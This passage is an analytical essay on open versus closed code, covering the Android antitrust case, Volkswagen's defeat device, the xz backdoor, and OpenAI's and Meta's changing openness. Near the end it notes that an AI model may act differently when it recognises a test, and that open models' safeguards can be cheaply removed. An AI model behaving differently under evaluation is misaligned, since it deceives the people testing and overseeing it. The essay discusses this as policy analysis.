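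The Commission believed Google's motive was to protect its income from search advertising. People tend to use whatever search engine comes with the phone. In 2016, more than 95% of searches on Android devices went through Google, compared with less than 25% on Windows Mobile devices, which came with Microsoft's Bing. Buyers of Windows phones may have liked Microsoft's products more than most people, so the comparison may exaggerate the effect, but probably not by enough to explain a gap of 70 points. A popular fork could have come with a different search engine, so Google had reason to fear forks even though it earned nothing from licensing Android.

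Google appealed, and in September 2022 the General Court upheld most of the decision, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court largely confirms the Commission’s decision* (2022). It threw out the finding on payments because the Commission had made mistakes in testing whether an equally efficient rival could have competed, and had refused Google a hearing on that test. It cut the fine to €4.125 billion. In the finding most directly relevant to the forking argument, the court agreed with the Commission that Android's open-source licence did not put enough competitive pressure on Google to offset its dominance. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed Google's last appeal on 2 July 2026 and left the reduced fine in place, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026).

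### Google's defence

Google said it was protecting app developers and users from incompatible versions of Android. In a post the day after the cancelled Acer launch, Google (2012) gave the example of a command that puts a phone to sleep for a given number of milliseconds. If one maker's version read the number as seconds, the phone would sleep a thousand times too long and Google Maps would barely work. Users would blame Android and leave, and developers would follow. Google offered makers a free set of tests to catch such faults.

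Google also argued that Android had widened competition. On the day of the 2018 decision, its *Android has created more choice, not less* counted more than 24,000 Android devices from over 1,300 brands. Google had spent billions of dollars on Android and gave it away, and it cited Amazon as proof that anyone could modify the system without signing an agreement.

Much of this is true. A small phone maker could never have paid for its own operating system and persuaded developers to write apps for it, and Android provided both for free. Compatible phones are also better for users than incompatible ones. But the Commission objected to Google's compatibility rules only where Google applied them to phones without its apps. The General Court held that Google could have protected its reputation by less restrictive means, such as barring makers of incompatible phones from using the names Google and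 Android. The court also said that rivals profiting from Google's investment was a consequence of Google's choice to publish the code.

The courts did not find that Fire OS or Aliyun would have succeeded without the agreements. The General Court accepted that Fire OS could have failed commercially for other reasons, but found it enough that the agreements had closed off the makers that could have sold it. Google told the Court of Justice that the agreements had made no difference. It argued that phone makers would have avoided incompatible forks anyway, because they needed Google's closed functions and Google was entitled to reserve those for compatible phones. The Court of Justice did not rule on whether this was true, because it hears appeals only on points of law.

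Google's argument was a reasonable defence against a fine, but it is worse for supporters of open source than the Commission's account of Android. If the Commission is right, illegal contracts stopped people from using their right to fork Android, and a regulator can ban those contracts. But if Google's account is correct, the right to fork was worth little even without the contracts.

### Forks without the contracts

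After the 2018 decision, Google began to let makers that used its apps in Europe also sell phones with forked versions of Android there, and it began to charge for the apps. If the agreements had been the main obstacle to forks, some large maker should have tried one within a few years. None has since won a large share of the European market with a fork, which suggests that other obstacles mattered more.

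Money is part of the reason. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (2025) describes Google's current terms in *Appendix C* to a decision on mobile platforms. A maker that wants to use the Android name promises to keep its devices compatible. It can then license Google's apps for a fee per device, and Google pays it for placing Search and Chrome prominently. The authority studied five makers that accounted for about 75% of Android smartphones in the UK in 2024. For all five, the placement payments at least covered the fees, and Google also gave them a share of its revenue. A maker that sells a phone with a forked version of Android gives up this income on that phone. The authority concluded that the arrangement makes it harder for a competing mobile platform to enter the market or grow.

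Huawei became the other test involuntarily in May 2019, when the US government restricted American companies from supplying it. Google could no longer license its apps for new phones from the Chinese firm, then one of the world's largest phone makers. Huawei could still use Android's open code, and it did, replacing Google's app store with its own. Its phone sales collapsed outside China, but its customers in China, where phones already came without Google's apps, hardly noticed the change.

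The loss of Google's apps can't explain all of that. From 2020 the United States also cut Huawei off from advanced chips, and Huawei sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, later that year. But the difference between China and the rest of the world is hard to explain without the apps, because the phones and the open code were much the same in both places. Huawei eventually stopped relying on Android. The version of HarmonyOS it released in 2024 no longer runs Android apps directly, so developers have to write new ones. Huawei could persuade them because it had a large home market where Google's apps gave nobody an advantage.

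The evidence from after 2018 therefore somewhat favours Google's account, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the agreements had been in force throughout the years when phone buyers and app developers were choosing their systems. A fork that had found customers in 2012 might have had plenty of apps by the time the ban was lifted.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Until 2025, Google did some of Android's development in public. It then made all of it private but promised to keep releasing the source code, according to Android Authority's *Google will develop the Android OS fully in private, and here's why* (2025). In 2026 it also cut source code releases from four a year to two, in the second and fourth quarters. LWN's *Google will now only release Android source code twice a year* reports that Google said this made development simpler and the code more stable, and that the schedule for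 security patches did not change.

The licence hasn't changed, and developers of a fork can still copy everything Google publishes. But they now see new features later, have less warning of changes that will break their own work, and can't object to a design while Google is developing it. A determined team can still maintain a fork, but doing so takes more work than before.

The change to how people install apps affects many more users. Android has always let users install apps from outside an official store, which is called sideloading. Google now wants developers to verify their identity before people can install their apps in the ordinary way on certified devices, meaning those that Google has approved to carry its own apps. The rules took effect in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand on 30 September 2026 (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially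 here*). They began with apps from seven stores, including those of Google, Samsung and Xiaomi (Google, *Android developer verification*). Google will extend them to the rest of the world in January 2027 (Simons, 2026, *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*). They will also cover every install source (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*).

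Critics see this as Google taking control of apps that it neither wrote nor sells. People can still install an app from an unregistered developer if they go through several extra steps and wait 24 hours, so the campaign Keep Android Open goes too far when it warns that Google will block every such app, with "no opt-out". Students, teachers and hobbyists can also share an app with up to 20 devices without showing a government ID or paying a fee, according to Google. The campaign also quotes F-Droid, a store for open-source apps, which calls the rules an "existential threat". F-Droid has better grounds for worry, since few people will wait a day to try an app from an unfamiliar store.

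Google presents the rules as a safety measure, and they may well be one. A criminal who has to show identification can't return under a new name as easily, and a 24-hour wait gives the victim of a phone scam time to think before installing what the caller recommends. The rules also give Google a say over who can easily reach Android users through any store. Evidence that the rules protect users from fraud would not refute the claim that they give Google more power over developers, because these could both be true.

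People who dislike the rules can still use a fork of Android, because the rules apply only to certified devices. But they would lose the Play Store and the apps that depend on Play Services, such as the taxi company's, so most people will put up with the 24-hour wait.

### What a fork needs from others

Android counts against the critic's rule but fits a narrower version well, in which a company publishes only the code that won't let its users leave. Google published code for Android and still abused its position, through the parts it kept closed and contracts about those parts. It published what phone makers needed to adopt Android, but not what they would have needed to leave it.

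Android weakens the supporter's argument more. LibreOffice could open its users' existing documents and needed nothing further from Oracle, so the right to copy the code was nearly enough once there were people to maintain it. A fork of Android needs apps from thousands of other companies, and those companies write for phones that have Google's closed functions. A right to fork helps little when someone else controls what the fork needs to be useful. Open-source AI may depend on compute in a similar way.

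Google already publishes Android's code, so regulators would achieve nothing by ordering it to. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission instead ordered Google to give rival AI assistants access to 11 Android functions, on terms comparable to those for its own assistant, Gemini. The functions include voice activation and the ability to act inside other apps, and Google must provide most of them by 1 August 2027, BTW Media reports. The order covers assistants, so it won't give forks of Android access to the Play Store. Rivals still have to build an assistant that people want to use, and the phone's other closed parts still belong to Google.

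## Hidden abuse in Volkswagen's closed code and the open-source xz library

Google could not hide its Android terms from the phone makers that signed them, but a company can hide other abuses from everyone outside it. Supporters of open source say public code makes those abuses easier to catch. This claim is more about safety than power, and two deliberate deceptions help test it. Volkswagen hid one in the closed software that ran its diesel engines, and an unknown attacker hid the other in xz, an open-source compression library that many Linux systems rely on.

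### How Volkswagen's software recognised a test

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, a serious health hazard. Carmakers can reduce these emissions, but doing so usually burns more fuel, hurts performance or increases wear. Regulators in the United States and Europe checked new models in a laboratory, where a driver ran the car on rollers and followed a fixed pattern of speeds. The main American city test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. Regulators published these patterns so that anyone could repeat the tests fairly, so carmakers also knew exactly what a test looked like.

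In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues worked out how Volkswagen used this knowledge. When the engine started under ordinary conditions, the software assumed that a test might be under way and kept pollution low. For each of several official tests, it stored the shortest and longest distance a car could have covered at each moment after setting off, and it compared the car's actual distance with these limits. Once the car had strayed outside the limits for every test, the software switched to dirtier settings. The technical documents called this function an "acoustic condition", which suggested that it had to do with engine noise.

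Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these diesels in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, and some emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Ars Technica reported as many as 11 million worldwide. Contag and colleagues found the time-and-distance check in software from as far back as May 2007. The EPA accused Volkswagen in September 2015, more than eight years later.

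### How outsiders caught it

The people who exposed Volkswagen tested cars on the road and did not read any code. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, knew of European diesels that passed laboratory tests but polluted far more on the road. It hired engineers at West Virginia University to see whether diesels sold in America did the same. The engineers drove three cars over varied routes with portable equipment that measured the exhaust (Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna, 2014).

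Two of the three vehicles were Volkswagens. One emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxide, and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). California's air regulator then pursued the matter. The EPA's routine testing had found nothing wrong.

The discovery was cheap and lucky. The contract was worth about $69,387, and "serendipity played a major role", according to slides from the university's engine research centre, CAFEE (2019). Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

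Volkswagen also improved the deception while California was investigating. In December 2014, it released software for some Passats that also checked the steering wheel. A car being tested on rollers doesn't need to be steered, so a driver who turned the wheel more than 20 degrees for more than a moment was probably on a road.

### Why nobody outside had read the code

Bosch, a parts supplier, built the engine computer and wrote its software, and Volkswagen adjusted the settings for each model. The cars contained only the compiled program, a list of processor instructions without the names and comments that help programmers follow code. Bosch did not publish the documents that explained the program, so Contag and colleagues got them from websites where car enthusiasts trade leaked files to tune their engines.

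With those documents, reading the code worked very well. The researchers wrote a program to search for the time-and-distance check and successfully ran it on 924 versions of the software. It found the check in 406 of them (44%), taking less than two minutes per version on average. But the researchers already knew what to look for, and their program could not detect a different, timer-based trick that they found by hand in the Fiat 500X. Because official tests are short, a car can pass by running cleanly only for about that long after it starts.

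American copyright law, which restricts bypassing technical locks on software, may have been another obstacle. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, had asked for an exemption for research on cars. EFF argued that the law had shielded Volkswagen's code from watchdogs, and pointed out that the EPA had opposed the exemption. National Law Review's *Did the Digital Millennium Copyright Act Hinder Researchers* (2015) questioned whether the law had made the difference. The law was probably a minor obstacle. Without the scandal, few researchers would have had a reason to spend months on one carmaker's engine software, and the people who caught Volkswagen did so by measuring exhaust on the road, which didn't require access to the code.

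Carmakers opposed the exemption, arguing that owners with access to the code would break emissions laws. The argument was self-serving but had some force. The cheating made the cars better to own in some ways, but it harmed everyone who breathed the exhaust. If Volkswagen had published the software under an open licence, some drivers would have chosen the dirty settings. Forking the code would not have protected their neighbours, which is the third-party harm objection. The neighbours needed someone on their side to be able to read the code, and regulators can demand that access without giving drivers a right to change it.

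### The backdoor in xz

Lasse Collin had maintained xz since 2009, largely alone and without pay. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him small, useful improvements. The following spring, other accounts complained that the project moved too slowly and pressed Collin to accept another maintainer. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reports that these accounts are widely thought to have been fakes, created to pressure Collin and then abandoned.

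The pressure worked, and by the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly. They later took over the releases and the website, according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). Most of Jia Tan's work was harmless. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) found that it included more documentation and translation than program code, and that only eight of Jia Tan's changes, all from 2024, were malicious.

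Those eight changes created a backdoor, a hidden way into a computer. Although xz doesn't handle logins, several versions of Linux had indirectly connected their remote-login program to it. On those systems, anyone with the attacker's secret key could have run commands on a server without a password.

Jia Tan released the first version with the backdoor on 24 February 2024. Within two weeks it was in the testing edition of Debian, a major version of Linux, and it also reached the beta of Fedora 40. On 28 March Jia Tan asked Ubuntu, another major version of Linux, to adopt the latest release. The same day, Andres Freund privately warned Debian and other Linux developers.

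Freund was a database programmer at Microsoft and had no role in xz. In his public warning, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) explained that he had noticed remote logins using too much processor time and errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. A failed login that should have taken about 0.3 seconds took 0.8. He first suspected Debian's copy of xz, then found that the fault came from the xz project itself.

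The backdoor had been publicly available for 33 days when it was discovered, and most affected systems ran pre-release software. Przymus and Durieux believe the attacker had timed it for Red Hat and Debian releases due that spring, and they know of nobody who used it. If the backdoor had run slightly faster, it might well have escaped notice long enough to reach a large share of the world's servers.

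### What public code did and did not contribute

Nobody caught the xz backdoor by reading the source code. Part of it was only in the packaged files that Linux distributors download, not in the public repository where reviewers would look. Such packages often differ from the repository for innocent reasons. Publishing Volkswagen's engine code would have left a similar gap, because clean published code proves little unless someone can check that the cars run it.

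Openness also gave the attacker, Jia Tan, a way to attack the process that delivers xz to its users. A stranger with no verified identity, Jia Tan earned the right to publish software for millions of computers by doing chores that an exhausted volunteer had no time for. At a company, the same person would at least have had to get hired. In *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), participants in a 2025 government meeting on software security said that users of closed software have to trust the vendor, while users of open software trust the code and the process that delivers it.

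However, closed code does not keep such attackers out. In 2020, hackers planted a backdoor in closed network-management software from the American company SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, and a security firm, itself a victim, discovered it about nine months later.

Public code helped most once Freund was suspicious. He could follow a half-second delay through programs from several projects, compare the xz package with its repository and publish the evidence, all without asking anyone's permission. Debian went back to a safe version the same day. Volkswagen's outside testers, by contrast, could show that the cars polluted but not why, and the EPA did not accuse the company until 16 months after their report.

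Open development had also nearly defeated the attack by accident. In late February, a programmer proposed removing the indirect connection between xz and the login program to reduce software dependencies. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* reports a suggestion that this change led the attacker to move faster.

Heartbleed, the most famous failure of public code, was an accidental flaw in OpenSSL, an open-source program that encrypts much of the traffic on the web. It let anyone read fragments of a server's memory, which could include passwords and secret keys. The faulty code was public from early 2012, but very few people had both the skill and a reason to check it, and no one reported the flaw until the spring of 2014.

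### Why openness might help attackers and defenders equally

People who argue about whether open code is secure usually have flaws like Heartbleed in mind. One side says many readers will find and fix the bugs, and the other says attackers will read the code too. Ross Anderson (2002), in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, argued that these effects cancel out under standard assumptions.

His argument starts from how testing improves software. Suppose a random test has a small chance Eᵢ of exposing bug number i. The chance that this bug survives t tests is then about e^(−Eᵢt), which falls quickly for an obvious bug and slowly for an obscure one. A large program has many bugs of very different difficulty. As testing goes on, the easy ones disappear and the remaining ones are harder and harder to find. Adding them all up gives a simple rule for E, the chance that the next test exposes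 a flaw:

E ≈ K/t

The rate at which flaws turn up depends on how good the code was to begin with. Doubling the testing only halves that rate, which is much slower progress than for a single bug.

Suppose that closing the code makes every bug λ times harder to find. This slows attackers by a factor of λ. But if defenders also lack the source, their past testing was only 1/λ as effective, so they have left more bugs for attackers to find. The two factors of λ cancel, and E is still K/t.

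As an example, let K be 1, let defenders test for 10,000 hours and let λ be 5. (In a later version of the argument, Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for mature software.)

| Who can read the code | What the defenders' testing was worth | Attacker's speed | Attacker's average time to find a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 hours | Full | 10,000 hours |
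| Neither side | 2,000 hours | One fifth | 10,000 hours |
| Defenders only | 10,000 hours | One fifth | 50,000 hours |

The last row looks like the position of a real software company, whose staff can read the code while attackers can't. Anderson replies that outsiders do most of the testing of a popular product. Suppose 50 employees with the source are each 100 times as effective as an outsider. Together they match 5,000 outsiders, which adds only 10% to the testing done by 50,000 customers who each spend the same number of hours on the product. This reply is good for mass-market software but much weaker for a specialised product with a few hundred users.

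### What breaks the symmetry

The result assumes that there are many bugs and that they are independent and statistically alike. It also assumes that testers find them at random and developers fix each one immediately. Anderson never claimed that real software meets these conditions. He compared his result to theorems in economics that identify which details matter by showing what happens without them.

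Vendors can be slow to repair flaws. Anderson cites a study in which IBM fixed faults in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. He also recalls that a vendor he gave nine months to fix a flaw before he published it spent the whole time arguing over which department was to blame. Open code has an advantage if someone other than the vendor can write the repair. But a repair protects only the people who install it, and attackers can study it to learn how to break into everyone else's machines.

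The quality of the original code, K, may differ too. Programmers may take more care when they know that strangers will read their work, and companies under pressure to release a product often leave known bugs in it. But companies can pay people to do dull work. Volunteers mostly fix what annoys them, so an obscure part of Linux may get far less attention from volunteers than from a hostile government, as xz did.

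Related bugs can also make obscurity fail suddenly. Banks protected cash-machine PINs for about 20 years with special processors that few outsiders examined. No attacks were published in that time because nobody was trying to find them. After researchers published the first ones in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

Rare bugs favour attackers whether the code is open or not. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each taking a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find any one of them. A defender who spends a million hours will find roughly 1,000 bugs, so the chance that the defender has already fixed the attacker's bug is about one in a thousand.

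Anderson's model deals with accidental flaws, which developers want to remove. It was never meant to cover deliberate abuse, which is the most important exception in the Volkswagen and xz cases. At Volkswagen, the people who could read the code were the ones cheating, and they had designed it to pass the tests meant to expose them. Publishing it would have helped only the people trying to catch them. When an owner deliberately abuses its code, openness favours the public, so supporters of open source are right to expect a benefit even if Anderson is right about ordinary bugs.

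### Comparing known flaws

Anderson made a rough comparison of Windows and GNU/Linux using figures from the early 2000s. Each had about 50 reported security flaws a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. If more users meant more testing, Windows should have been far more reliable. Anderson inferred that Linux made up the difference through better code or more effective testing. He may be right, but more popular systems also attract more people looking for flaws to exploit, so equal counts aren't enough to confirm his explanation.

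Counts of published flaws are a weak test of Anderson's prediction for another reason. A company can find a flaw in its own closed product, repair it in a routine update and never tell anyone, while an open project's repairs are public. Equal numbers of published flaws could therefore mean that the closed products had more. Anderson suggested a better test, which was to follow a program that had split into open and closed versions and see which version became reliable faster. Both would begin with the same bugs, so the quality of the original programmers could not explain the result.

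### Whether proprietary vendors committed the worst abuses

The supporter in the 2010 thread thought proprietary vendors had committed many of the software industry's worst abuses. The Volkswagen case strongly supports this. General Motors also paid an $11 million fine over Cadillacs it sold from 1991 to 1995. Their engines ran dirtier when the air conditioning was on, because official tests took place with it off. Collin was a victim of the xz deception and gained nothing from it, so xz is not really a counterexample.

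Known cases also understate abuse in closed code. Fiat's timer came to light only because researchers were already studying the same Bosch computer and had access to leaked documents. Domke and Burger describe taking apart the software of dozens of engine computers and finding suspicious logic that more often than not "ended up being a court-approved 'defeat device'". Those engines were not a random sample, but the result suggests that Volkswagen was unusual mainly in being caught first. The International Council on Clean Transportation's *Reassessment of Excess NOx from European Diesel Cars* has since looked for "suspicious" emissions across European diesels, but it can only estimate how many carmakers cheated.

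Open projects may also have undiscovered backdoors, since another attacker as patient as Jia Tan might have avoided the half-second delay. But anyone who suspects a backdoor in open code can inspect the source, so more abuse probably goes undiscovered in closed code. The supporter was probably right, then, that closed code had the worse record.

That still doesn't show that opening the code would have made Volkswagen honest. The selection objection applies here, since a company planning to cheat would hardly choose to publish the evidence. But if a law had forced every carmaker to publish its engine code, Volkswagen would have had to explain why its software stored the distance profile of official emissions tests, or hide the cheating better. Some engineers would surely have tried to hide it, but with a much greater risk of being caught.

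### What carries over to AI weights

Volkswagen's outside testers measured the cars' behaviour under conditions that the company had not chosen, without needing to understand the software. The same approach is right for AI models. Like Volkswagen's software, a model can respond differently to something that looks like a test, so testers need to make their trials resemble ordinary use.

Outsiders can test a model more easily when they have its weights, because a company that runs a closed model can see who is testing it and could treat them differently from ordinary customers. But outsiders can still learn a good deal about a closed model, just as the engineers in West Virginia learned about Volkswagen's closed code by driving the car.

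A model's weights can't be read the way source code can. Volkswagen's "acoustic condition" was a separate piece of logic, and once researchers knew what to look for, a program could find it in hundreds of versions of the software. Hidden behaviour in a model's weights isn't contained in a separate piece that someone could find and delete. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) gives a harmless example. If a model uses the word "delve" too often, outsiders can notice the habit and may guess that it came from Nigerian English in the training data, but they can't trace it without that data. Someone who had xz's packaged release but no repository to compare it with would face much the same problem.

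Anderson's symmetry also covers less of the danger from AI. It applies fairly well to flaws that let an attacker turn someone's model against them, since both attacker and defender can study the weights. It also applies to AI systems that search for software flaws, which speed up both sides unless one side gets them first. But the symmetry depends on defenders repairing the software that attackers want to break into. Someone misusing an open model runs their own copy and has no reason to install a repair. Nobel and colleagues report that a determined person could remove an open model's safeguards for less than $200. A company can repair a closed model for all its users at once, whereas the developer of an open model can only publish a safer version, and the people it is worried about may not switch.

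## Openness promised and withdrawn at OpenAI and Meta

In 2015 OpenAI's founders promised to share their work because they feared that one company would control advanced AI. In 2020 OpenAI kept its language model GPT-3 on its own servers, partly so that it could cut off anyone who misused it. Meta also went from publishing its best models to keeping them closed, and later partly returned to publishing them. Mark Zuckerberg ran Meta throughout, and several of OpenAI's founders stayed through most of its changes, so new people with worse intentions can't explain much of what happened. This makes the two companies a useful test of the selection objection.

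### The promise of 2015

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research company, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The copy in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) ends that phrase with "as is possible safely" instead, which leaves more room to withhold work. OpenAI also said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents with the world.

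The blogger Scott Alexander responded within a week in his essay *Should AI Be Open?* He quoted an interview in which the journalist Steven Levy asked the co-chairs whether a Dr. Evil could use their work too. Altman replied that because most people are good, many AIs would work to stop the occasional bad actor, whereas nothing could counteract a single AI far more powerful than the rest. Altman's argument is a larger-scale version of the 2010 supporter's, and it has the same weakness when attacking is easier than defending.

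Alexander thought the founders were worrying about the wrong danger. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral would win a fair race because skipping the tests saves time. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and make the race unfair in Dr. Good's favor. But if Dr. Good publishes everything, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch the system on while Dr. Good is still testing.

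The argument depends on AI being hard to control and on a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes very quickly from roughly an animal's intelligence to far beyond a human's. Giving everyone their own AI would then achieve little, because there would be hardly any time between the first useful system and one that nobody controls. Alexander also doubted that a monopoly would be bad enough to justify the risk, since Microsoft had once looked unbeatable and governments could break up or regulate a company that grew too powerful. This was the weakest part of the essay, because antitrust enforcement is slow. Google's last appeal over Android failed eight years after the European Commission's decision, and the leader in a hard takeoff would need far less time to grow too powerful to regulate.

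The founders read the essay. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows that an unnamed correspondent sent it to Musk on 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, and asked for his counter-arguments. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, offered none and wrote that as AI came closer, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that OpenAI did not have to share the science. For the time being, he thought sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

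The founders had planned exceptions before they announced OpenAI. In November 2015 Altman proposed bylaws requiring board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity. The following March another founder, Greg Brockman, wrote in a draft reply to a *Wired* fact-checker that giving research away was best in the short term but might not be later.

In 2010, one commenter described publishing code as a way for a group to show that it would not keep its results for itself. But OpenAI published partly to hire people, and its founders privately expected to publish less later, so an outsider would have been wrong to take its publishing as a lasting commitment.

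### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI first withheld a major model in February 2019. The model, GPT-2, could write coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI worried in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI published a much smaller version, then released larger ones in stages so that people had time to study each before the next came out.

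Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The medium version scored 6.07, the next largest 6.72 and the full model 6.91, so the full model was only slightly more convincing than one already public. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremist groups could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda. But OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone was misusing it, and published the full weights after nine months. By then other developers had released larger models, and OpenAI knew of five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*.

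Withholding GPT-2 therefore gained a few months at most, roughly as OpenAI had predicted. The decision is also good evidence that OpenAI's concern about misuse was sincere, because it had no product to protect. It would soon need one, though. OpenAI (2024) says that its leaders realised in early 2017 that building AGI would take compute costing billions of dollars a year. The non-profit raised less than about $140 million in total from donors, so in March 2019 OpenAI announced a company that could pay investors a limited return.

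GPT-3 followed in June 2020. OpenAI offered it only through an API, a connection that lets customers send text to a model and receive its answers while the weights stay with the developer. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing GPT-3: sales would pay for research, most organisations could not afford to run a model that large, and the company could respond to misuse by changing or ending access.

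The second reason shows how the two sides can mean different things by spreading power. More people could use GPT-3, because a small business that could never have run the model could now rent it. But only OpenAI could change or withdraw the model. OpenAI also reviewed every application before it went live and could refuse or withdraw approval.

Some evidence supports the third reason. In a comment to the US government, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to detect and shut out state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It could not have done this if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines. The hackers may have moved to other tools, so the example is better evidence that a closed developer can detect misuse than that it can prevent the harm.

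With GPT-4, in March 2023, OpenAI also stopped describing how it built its models. Its technical report left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. In *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*, Mollman (2023) quoted Sutskever as saying of the company's earlier openness, "We were wrong." Sutskever expected that people would one day find it easy to do great harm with such models, but he admitted that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He also told Kahn (2023), for *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*, that the secrecy was mainly about competition. Sutskever had good reason to emphasise safety, so these admissions are more convincing than the official explanation.

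Musk complained that OpenAI, which he had helped found as an open-source counterweight to Google, had become a closed company that Microsoft effectively controlled. He had agreed in 2016 that OpenAI should share less over time, so his complaint about secrecy is hard to take at face value. His complaint about Microsoft is more serious, because the founders had promised to prevent a concentration of power, and depending on one very large investor may contribute to one.

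### The return with gpt-oss

OpenAI continued to publish the weights of some models, such as CLIP, which matches images with text, and Whisper, which transcribes speech. But after GPT-2, it released no open-weight language model until August 2025.

In January 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, while admitting that the Chinese company DeepSeek, which published its models' weights, had reduced OpenAI's lead (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI announced an open model in March. Its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said that customers wanted to fine-tune models, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data (quoted in Willison, 2025). An executive at the data company Databricks told Fortune that an open model would also give OpenAI a presence among customers who didn't want ChatGPT.

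OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) announced two models on 5 August, released under the permissive Apache licence that Google uses for Android. The larger one came close to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller paid models, on core reasoning tests. Goldman's *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (2025) noted that OpenAI was still keeping its most valuable technology to itself. On 7 August, OpenAI launched its new flagship, GPT-5, as a closed model.

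Safety did affect the timing. OpenAI postponed the release indefinitely in July over security concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*, and tested the larger model for misuse before publishing it. A company interested only in winning back developers from DeepSeek would have had little reason to wait. But competition explains OpenAI's return to open weights in 2025 much better. Safety can't explain it, because models were by then far more capable than GPT-3, which OpenAI had judged safer to keep closed.

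### Bostrom on openness and racing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, developed the worry about Dr. Amoral into a fuller analysis in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), which treats openness as several separate choices. A developer can be more or less open about its source code, science, data, safety techniques, goals and systems' capabilities. In principle, a lab could even let outsiders listen to its meetings through always-on microphones.

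Bostrom was most interested in how openness would affect the control problem of making a very advanced AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem of getting the people who hold it to use it for the common good. He thought openness about safety techniques and goals was plausibly good, whether one cares mainly about people alive today or gives equal weight to future generations. It could let outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. Openness about code and science, and possibly about capabilities, worried him more because it could make the AI race closer.

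Developers progress at different speeds partly because each knows things the others don't. If they all have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in compute and data, and more of them will be near the front. One developer is then less likely to get far enough ahead to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself, which was OpenAI's original argument for openness. But a careful leader also has less time before somebody catches up. Sharing algorithms can't have one effect without the other, because a monopolist's lead and a careful developer's lead depend on the same secrets.

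Bostrom imagines that making an AI safe takes six months of work after the rest of the system is finished. Some of this work may have to wait because it depends on the details of the finished AI. The table adds invented figures for the leader's head start and is based on the assumption that the nearest rival skips the safety work.

| What developers share | Leader's head start | Safety work | Leader's position when its AI is safe |
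|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 months | 6 months | 3 months ahead |
| Code and science | 2 months | 6 months | 4 months behind |
| Safety techniques only | 9 months | 4 months | 5 months ahead |
| Code, science and safety techniques | 2 months | 4 months | 2 months behind |

When developers share code and science, the careless rival finishes after two months, and its unsafe AI runs for four months before the leader's safe one is ready. Sharing safety techniques helps in either case by shortening the work, but in this example it doesn't save enough time to make up for the lost head start.

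More rivals make the problem worse, because only one of them has to skip the safety work and a larger group would find it harder to agree to wait.

A safety measure that makes an AI less effective sets its developer back in a similar way. Bostrom gives the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. If rivals' systems double in speed every four months, using the safe one puts a developer in effect about 27 months behind. Only a developer with an enormous lead could accept that for long.

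A head start gives a leader time to be cautious, but the leader could spend all nine months making its AI more powerful or selling it. The argument also holds only if finishing first matters a great deal. If the careless rival gains no lasting advantage in its four months and does no irreversible damage, the careful developer can accept coming second. Regulators could also remove most of the competitive disadvantage of safety work by requiring every developer to do it.

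Bostrom's stronger objection to OpenAI's founding argument is that many AIs might not keep one another in check. If everyone builds on the same published code, their AIs may share a fault and fail together. Having many AIs also doesn't guarantee that any will protect people. Bostrom points out that competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that once lived alongside them.

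He was less sure about who would gain power. If algorithms are public and compute decides the outcome, influence over AI will roughly follow existing wealth and political power, since governments and rich companies can buy the most chips. But if the last obstacle is a single idea, openness helps small groups, because they can use everyone else's discoveries and need only add the final one. Without openness, a group has to make every discovery itself, which favours large organisations.

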